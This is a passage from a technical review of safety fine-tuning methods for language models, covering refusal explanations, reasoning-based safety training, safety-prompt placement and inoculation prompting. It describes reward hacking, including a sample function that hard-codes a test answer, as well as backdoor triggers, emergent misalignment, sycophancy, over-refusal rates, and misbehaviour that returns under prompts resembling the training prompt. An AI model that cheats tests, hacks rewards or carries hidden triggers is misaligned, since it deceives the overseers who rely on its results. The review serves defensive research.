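| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 28.83 | 58.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.87 | 86.50 |
| Mistral-7B | Usual answers | 18.34 | 73.20 |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 10.54 | 70.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.86 | 79.83 |
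| Llama-3-8B | Usual answers | 37.74 | 68.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 35.07 | 60.61 |

After the harmless training, NEST has the lowest rate of harmful answers on all three models, 16 to 19 percentage points below fixed refusals. But the models trained on NEST's explanations still gave harmful answers to about 60% to 70% of the requests, so they had lost most of their safety.

The results also cast doubt on whether NEST always helps a model keep its safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 points with fixed refusals. The final rate was lower with NEST only because it started much lower. On Llama-3-8B, the rate rose by 26 points with NEST and by 38 with fixed refusals, so NEST did preserve more safety.

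Using the instruction-tuned model's usual answers, without NEST's special instruction, brought between 58% and 81% of the final improvement over fixed refusals. On Mistral-7B, NEST's further advantage was three points, close to the variation between runs.

The fixed refusals may also be an unusually weak baseline. Llama-3-8B trained on them answered 42% of AdvBench requests before any harmless training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B on refusal statements alone and recorded 3% on the same benchmark. The judges and training settings differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in judges alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Safety examples made up a tenth of the data for NEST and a fifth for Kim and Kim. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger share of safety examples improved both immediate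 and retained safety but made the model somewhat less useful.

They also combined NEST with the remedy from Qi and colleagues, placing the explanation after the start of a harmful answer. On all three models, the attack success rate after each stage was higher than with NEST alone. For Llama-3-8B, it was 63.75% after safety training and 79.46% after harmless training. This may be because Qi and colleagues started from a model that already refused reliably, whereas these base models were still learning to refuse.

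### Other judges and harmless requests

A judge might give an explanation a better safety score just because it sounds responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescored the answers of safety-trained Llama-3-8B models with Llama Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe. It flagged 35.6% of answers as unsafe after training with NEST and 44.6% after training with fixed refusals. NEST also scored better on a second rubric, StrongREJECT.

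Explanations can also reveal harmful details, so the researchers counted answers that complied and contained specific, usable information. NEST had fewer of these at the main threshold (20.8% compared with 23.5%), but more at a stricter threshold that counted only the more detailed answers (5.2% compared with 4.0%). Both gaps are small, about 14 and 6 answers out of 520, but the second suggests that NEST is not safer at every level of detail.

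To check whether NEST made the model refuse everything, the researchers used XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model refused harmless requests about equally often after training with NEST (9.6%) and with fixed refusals (9.2%), a difference of one request in 250. It also refused about the same share of unsafe requests, 75.5% with NEST and 76.0% with fixed refusals.

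The clearest evidence for better retention comes from a second training stage on mathematics, where NEST started with a higher refusal rate and lost less of it. After three passes through GSM8K, the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-3-8B refused fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST, and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

The judge did not seem to give answers better safety scores just for being longer. Among answers that counted as refusals, longer ones scored slightly worse, and padding a short refusal with empty text brought no advantage. Longer training answers could still be what helps a model keep its safety, but NEST's explanations are also more varied, more familiar to the model and more closely tied to the request, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. An experimenter could separate these factors by training models separately on long fixed explanations, on short reasons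 written for each request, and on long explanations matched to the wrong requests.

### Preference training and perplexity

NEST brought smaller gains with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. For each request, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model itself and used two scoring models to pick a preferred answer that was safe and helpful. They compared training with these preferred answers to training with the dataset's original pairs. After further training on harmless data, the attack success rate was 71.3% with NEST and 75.4% with the original pairs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 84.4% and 86.8% for Alpaca-7B, and 45.8% and 48.5% for Vicuna-7B.

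Right after preference training with either set of pairs, Mistral gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 500 requests. After further training on harmless data, it gave them to more than 7 in 10. An excellent safety score before fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence that a model will stay safe afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to predict this loss without training a model twice, using the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's answers to safety prompts under the original model. Within each combination of model and dataset, higher perplexity went with a larger rise in harmfulness, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all the combinations together, the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity accounts for about 8% of the variation. Reducing perplexity below about 3 brought no proportional benefit.

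Even the higher correlations may overstate the link between familiar wording and preserved safety. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on fixed refusals that followed a harmful opening, its attack success rate was 77.4% after safety training and 82.0% after harmless training. Its perplexity was 3.59, almost the same as with NEST. A model that complies with most harmful requests writes ordinary text, which has low perplexity, and it has little safety left to lose. It therefore fits the correlation even though familiar wording did not protect its safety.

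A more convincing test used one pool of safe answers from Alpaca-7B and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred one. After harmless training, the attack success rate was 58.6% when the rule picked the answer with the lowest perplexity and 65.8% when it picked the one with the highest. A random safe answer gave 61.0%, and NEST's own rule gave 60.8%. Familiar wording thus seems to help somewhat, while NEST's rule did no better than chance. (The main results for this model are much worse, at 84.4% with NEST, so the two sets of runs must have used different settings.)

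### The refusal statement and the reasons

Kim and Kim isolate parts of a refusal that NEST changes together. They had a model edit 256 safety examples, whose answers contain a refusal statement and reasons, into several versions. They then fine-tuned base models on each version, mixed with 1,024 Alpaca examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

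| Training answer to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered, % | Harmless requests answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 2 / 2 | 39 / 41 |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 2 / 4 | 60 / 54 |
| Refusal statement only | 3 / 2 | 48 / 44 |
| Reasons only | 2 / 6 | 71 / 60 |
| Reasons that name the action | 4 / 5 | 80 / 72 |
| Reasons in general terms | 3 / 2 | 66 / 60 |

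Moving the refusal statement from the start of a refusal to the end is almost pure reformatting. It raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 39% to 60% on one test and from 41% to 54% on the other, and barely changed the share of harmful requests it answered. Opening with the refusal statement apparently teaches the model to refuse when it sees a phrase like "blow up", before it has considered the rest of the request.

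Removing the statement altogether helped further. Naming the action also helped, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behaviour is illegal". The two versions have nearly the same length and structure, so this is direct evidence that grounding matters. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. The changes also led to a few more answers to harmful requests, with the highest rate in the table at 6%.

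The reasons mattered more than the statements for resisting adversarial requests. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% of these requests after training on statements alone, 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 27%, 15% and 16%.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) also finds that reasons reduce needless refusals. When Gemma-2B was trained on safety data that included reasons written by another model, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 74% to 79% on one test and from 68% to 83% on another. Unlike the NEST experiments, these studies measure behaviour only immediately after safety training.

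### Training on reasoning about safety

Reasons can also come before the answer, as a written assessment of the request. *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RATIONAL, which fine-tunes a model on such assessments, each followed by a response. For the counterfeiting request, the model might write that the user wants to produce forged money, probably for fraud, and that a safe answer could cover how to recognise forgeries. The model itself generates the reasoning it is trained on, so that it can draw on what it has already learned about harm and context.

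*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds written rules and deliberate mistakes. A reasoning model receives a request, five safety rules, five rules about being helpful and, in many cases, a piece of its own earlier reasoning that may lead towards a harmful answer. The model has to notice any mistake in that reasoning and continue safely. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful. A classifier then discards refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones.

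The model trains on the remaining examples without the rules in its context, and the loss excludes the flawed reasoning. As in the examples from Qi and colleagues, the model learns to recover from a bad start. The trained model generates the data for another round, but each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model.

After two rounds, the average attack success rate on six sets of adversarial requests fell from 78.1% to 6.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 79.2% to 4.2% for Qwen3-14B. (The paper also gives an average equivalent to 5.9% for Qwen3-14B, but its six scores average 4.2%.) When the models were trained on reasoning about the same rules without the flawed openings and hints, the rates were 18.9% and 12.6%. Average accuracy on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests changed by half a point or less.

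After training, the distilled DeepSeek model refused fewer harmless requests (11.6%, down from 12.9%), but Qwen3-14B refused more (14.1%, up from 6.0%). Without the rules about being helpful, the rates after training were higher, at 15.9% for the DeepSeek model and 18.7% for Qwen3-14B.

Another dataset, STAR-1, which is unrelated to STAR-S, contains 1,000 examples of safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. When Wu and colleagues trained the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on it, refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.4% to 14.4%. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the same dataset raised refusals from 1.6% to 36.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Developers therefore can't assume that reasoning data with little effect on one model will also have little effect on a smaller one.

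### Rewriting a refusal around a legitimate need

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is closer to reformatting, because the model rewrites an answer it has already given. The model first rewrites the user's request as a safe question that keeps any legitimate need behind it. The counterfeiting request, for example, might become a question about how to recognise forged notes. The model then revises its original answer using both versions of the request. The guidelines for rewriting the request draw on moral philosophy, especially John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting a person's freedom.

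A model judge keeps the revised answers that it rates as more helpful than the originals. The model then trains on these answers paired with the original requests, so it learns to give the safer and more useful answer without the intermediate steps.

The researchers tested seven models on sensitive requests. After training, the judge found Llama-3.1-8B's answers more helpful than the original model's in 89.7% of cases and less helpful in 9.1%. Phi-4 and two Qwen models also improved, but the two Mistral models did not. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of a sample of 50 comparisons. Because the judge had also selected the training data, its ratings could favour SHARD, but two judges from other developers reached the same overall conclusion.

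Most of the benefit came from revising the answer. Before any fine-tuning, with Qwen3.5-9B on one of the two datasets, the judge preferred SHARD's answers in 48.5% of cases and the originals in 7.3%. When the researchers skipped rewriting the request, the figures were 49.7% and 11.9%. When they skipped revising the answer, the figures were 21.3% and 74.9%.

It is less clear that SHARD reduces refusals of harmless requests. Across the seven models before fine-tuning, its revised answers won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4% on the most harmful requests, but won 31.9% and lost 32.0% on requests labelled harmless. The gain therefore comes mainly from saying something useful while withholding dangerous help, as in the redirecting answer about banknotes. Llama Guard judged 91.5% to 100% of the answers safe, depending on the model and test.

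Manoranjan and colleagues also compared SHARD with RATIONAL. Fine-tuning on RATIONAL's reasoning made the two Qwen models more helpful and both Mistral models less helpful. With Llama-3.1-8B, 60.5% of the comparisons with the original answers were ties, largely because the trained model gave bare refusals. The researchers argue that reasoning about the original request makes a model focus on whether to answer, at the expense of how to answer. But learning from a model's own reasoning is central to RATIONAL, and the researchers used reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all seven models, so most of them learned from another model's reasoning.

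The main experiments on STAR-S and SHARD do not fine-tune the model on further harmless data after safety training, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would last through such fine-tuning.

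## Changing the prompt instead of the answer

A developer can also change what fine-tuning teaches by altering the prompts and keeping the answers the same. The prompt is not a training target, but the probability of every answer token depends on it. Training with an added instruction makes the answer more likely when that instruction is present. Whether the answer also becomes more likely without the instruction depends on how far the model generalises. The same answer can therefore teach either a general habit or one that appears only after a particular kind of prompt.

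### Keeping the safety prompt out of training

Many developers precede each user's request with a safety prompt, a short text that tells the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful content. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it only in use, although the obvious approach is to include it in fine-tuning so that training matches use.

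They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, then tested each resulting model with and without it. They did the same with medical conversations (ChatDoctor), a general instruction dataset (OpenOrca) and a second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the attack success rate on 400 direct harmful requests, counting only responses that GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score.

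| Model and training data | No safety prompt, % | In training and use, % | In training only, % | In use only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 11.00 | 18.08 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 3.05 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 36.25 | 21.50 | 18.50 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 22.75 | 27.00 | 36.25 | 4.50 |

A safety prompt makes most models safer, so the fairest comparison is between models that both have it at test time. After training on GSM8K, Llama answered 18.08% of the harmful requests if training had included the safety prompt and 1.08% if it hadn't. The training questions and answers were identical, so the difference comes from the text in front of them. Leaving the safety prompt out of training lowered accuracy on GSM8K slightly, from 33.5% to 30.0%. The original model scored 20.3% without a safety prompt.

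Lyu and colleagues suggest that any tendency to comply learned from harmless data appears most readily under the template used in training. The Llama results fit this. After training with the safety prompt, the model was less safe with that prompt than without it on all three datasets, as if the prompt had become a cue to comply. Replacing it with a different safety prompt still left the model noticeably less safe, so the effect was not limited to the exact wording used in training. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not show the same reversal.

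However, changing the prompt after training isn't enough by itself to keep a model safe, because the content of the new prompt matters too. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K without a safety prompt and then switched to the Alpaca project's template, which has no safety instructions, the attack success rate rose from 11.00% to 20.50%. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

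The method also helped when the training data included refusals. With 2,483 safety examples added to GSM8K, the model complied with at most 3.5% of direct harmful requests under every combination of templates. But the researchers also wrote 100 requests that start like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful demand. These requests match the style of the training data, a problem like the one SafeStyle addresses. The model complied with 12% of them when the safety prompt was present during both training and use, and with 4% when it was present only during use.

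Those last figures and the OpenOrca results are less certain because they come from single runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that, across 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, every training setting it examined affected the safety measurements, often substantially. The main GSM8K result for Llama is more secure because it averages three runs, and the 17-point gap is far larger than the variation between them. Later work has used the method as a baseline for preventing other unwanted behaviour, but that doesn't replicate the original result on refusals.

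### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers use inoculation prompting when the training answers contain something the model should not learn. They add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt and remove it when the model goes into use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

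Suppose a training prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, and supplies one test, in which the list [4, 9, 2] should give 9. The training answer is:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return 9
```

This code passes the test but fails on almost every other list. A model trained on many such answers learns to cheat. The inoculated version keeps the answer but adds to the prompt an instruction that the code should "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs". The answer now does what the prompt asks, so it is no longer an example of cheating on an ordinary request.

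Wichers and colleagues tested this on the base model Qwen-2-7B, training it on short programming problems whose answers all cheated in this way. They ran each solution on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as correct if it passed all three tests and as a cheat if it passed only the visible one. When given an ordinary prompt, the inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than the model trained on the same answers without inoculation. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts also solved more problems than the original model.

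That improvement is plausible because the cheating answers are still valid Python functions in the requested format, and a base model has a lot to learn about following such requests. Mixtral Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved only slightly. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much worse as inoculation prompts, so a change of prompt between training and use can't explain the whole effect. All four inoculation prompts also did better than the approach of Lyu and colleagues, which for cheating means training the model as usual and then asking for a general solution when it is used.

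### Does the wanted skill survive?

The other experiments by Wichers and colleagues had similar results. One trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best inoculation prompt restored most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data. In another experiment, users in the training data always proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers, so a small Gemma model learned to agree with users whether they were right or wrong. Most inoculation prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this tendency but slightly lowered accuracy on the divisor problems.

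Tan and colleagues measured more directly how well two traits can be separated. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers in all-capitals Spanish. When the training prompt asked for capitals, all of the model's later answers were in Spanish without capitals. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, only 35% of the later answers were in capitalised English under an ordinary system prompt, and 75% were when the system prompt also asked for concise answers. How much of the wanted trait the model keeps therefore depends on which trait the developer inoculates against and on the system prompt in use.

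The same group applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. For instance, training on insecure code can lead a model to praise Nazis. The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example in three datasets, which covered insecure code, mild cheating, and odd tastes in art and music. This greatly reduced broad misbehaviour in all three cases, but the models still wrote insecure code, cheated on similar tasks and expressed odd tastes. The prompt described a malicious character, so it didn't inoculate against these narrow habits. To prevent insecure code as well, a developer would need a prompt that asks for insecure code.

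### Less pressure to change the default

Both groups' explanation comes down to the distribution gap. If the prompt already makes the model cheat, training has little reason to change the model's default behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Let d(r | q) be the probability of answer r to question q in the training data, p the probability under the original model and s the inoculation instruction. Then

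$$\ln\frac{d(r \mid q)}{p(r \mid s, q)} = \ln\frac{d(r \mid q)}{p(r \mid q)} - \ln\frac{p(r \mid s, q)}{p(r \mid q)}$$

The left side is the gap that training has to close when the instruction s is present. It equals the gap without s minus the amount by which s alone raises the log-probability of the answer. As an invented example, suppose the training data always contain the cheating answer, which the model would write with probability 0.01 normally and 0.6 when asked to cheat. The gap is then 4.6 without s and 0.5 with it.

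Wichers and colleagues turn this into a prediction about behaviour:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}})$$

Here T_before and T_after are the rates of a trait under an ordinary prompt before and after training, T_data is its rate in the training answers, and T_asked is the original model's rate under the inoculation prompt. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. If a model never cheats under an ordinary prompt, cheats 80% of the time when asked to, and is trained only on answers that cheat, then with k = 1 its ordinary rate rises to 20%, compared with 100% without inoculation.

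The equation also applies to wanted traits, so a good inoculation prompt should bring out the bad trait without bringing out the good one. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were playful and brief, and the inoculation prompt asked for brevity. The model learned nearly as much playfulness as with ordinary training and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had partly brought out the empathy that the researchers wanted to teach.

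Other results support the explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour in the original model were also better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers using only the Alice prompt, and it continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the second made the model answer in German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore protected the model only when the model already associated that prompt with German. A similar experiment with capital letters showed a weaker effect.

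The fifth of those cases, the Qwen-2 experiment on cheating, doesn't fit the equation. None of the inoculation prompts made the original model cheat, so T_asked was zero and the equation predicts no protection, yet the prompts worked. The researchers attribute the lack of cheating to the base model's poor understanding of instructions. The model may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning, which an equation based only on the original model wouldn't account for.

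An experiment by Tan and colleagues on hidden preferences is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Like Nief and colleagues, they fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers. Their lists came from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had been told to love owls. The fine-tuned model named owls as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the rise, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" rather than to like the animal.

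A simpler explanation is that a model can tie what it learns to any fixed prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven inoculation set-ups and found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep traits from appearing when that prompt is absent. In the equation, this makes k small, which weakens the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt during training reduced the problem. Future comparisons should therefore include an irrelevant fixed prompt as a control, as Wichers and colleagues did.

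Which tokens count towards the loss may also matter. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the loss covered both the prompt and the answer than when it covered only the answer, as is usual.

### The trait can return under similar prompts

Inoculation lowers the rate of a trait under ordinary prompts, but the model may still have learned it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested this on three datasets, including one of insecure code. The inoculated models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment, but they misbehaved when the system prompt repeated the inoculation prompt, and sometimes when it only resembled that prompt in form. Even harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour.

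*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the effect of similar prompts in a related method that ties the unwanted behaviour to a newly created token. Under the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. Adding that the assistant was in "quarantine mode" raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.37, even without the token. "Simulation mode" and "sandbox mode" had smaller effects.

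Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers and used no inoculation prompt. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss the problem after either method, so the tests should include the training prompt, variations on it and its negation.

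Users could also bring the behaviour back on purpose. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to obey explicit requests for the bad behaviour. One of these, Qwen-2.5-7B, also became more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Tan and colleagues saw a slight rise in harmful answers too, but it wasn't statistically significant.

Several newer methods are designed to narrow the association. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written request with a new token, trained on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. The developer removes the token's learned representation before release, so users cannot type it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves a small set of clean examples without the inoculation prompt, to teach the model to keep the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This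 substantially reduced unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than inoculating every example.

### Prompts that don't fit the data

A developer has to know about a trait before asking for it, but the description can sometimes be vague. Tan and colleagues found this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A prompt saying that the model was malicious whenever the request contained "an unusual token" protected against the backdoor without naming the trigger. A prompt that mentioned only malice was much less effective. Some traits may be impossible to bring out with a prompt, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) devotes three of its nine test set-ups to such traits.

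Small changes in wording can matter as much as the description. In the divisor experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation prompt, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much less well. Prompts that asked for praise reduced how often the model praised users but not how often it agreed with their mistakes. The wording therefore determines which part of the behaviour the model fails to learn, and a developer may not discover a poor choice until after training.

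Reducing a bad behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a good one will replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the divisor task to prevent models from relying on shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim. If a test counted only agreement, a model that stopped agreeing would look successful even if it never gave the right answer.

Asking for a trait that the data don't contain seems less risky. Wichers and colleagues used their inoculation prompts on clean versions of the datasets and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although training on clean Reddit replies did make the model worse at following instructions. Their preliminary experiments on cheating and toxic replies suggest that inoculation protects less well as training goes on, perhaps because training changes how the model understands the prompt.

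### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

These results all come from supervised fine-tuning or closely related training on fixed text. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for cheating may also lead the model to produce more cheating, which it then learns from. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues propose having the model answer an ordinary prompt, then training it on that answer with the request for cheating added to the prompt. They also cite 2025 work by Azarbal and colleagues, who varied the prompts during reinforcement learning and reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

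According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. An inoculation prompt can allow reward hacking on a coding task without asking for it, so that a model that hacks isn't breaking a rule. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note by a co-author of earlier work on the method, describes this as turning a narrowly misaligned action into a benign one during training.

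Anthropic's training probably uses the model's own answers and includes written reasoning, so Dubiński and colleagues tested each condition separately in supervised fine-tuning. Each made misbehaviour under similar prompts less common, but neither eliminated it. This suggests the problem may be milder in reinforcement learning, though an experiment with fixed answers can't establish that.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to reward hack during training. Without a countermeasure, misalignment rose as the hacking began. Models whose training prompts described hacking as acceptable also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. The researchers then tried to get the same effect without a prompt, by first training a model on synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.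 The model expressed this belief far more often, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but it still became misaligned.
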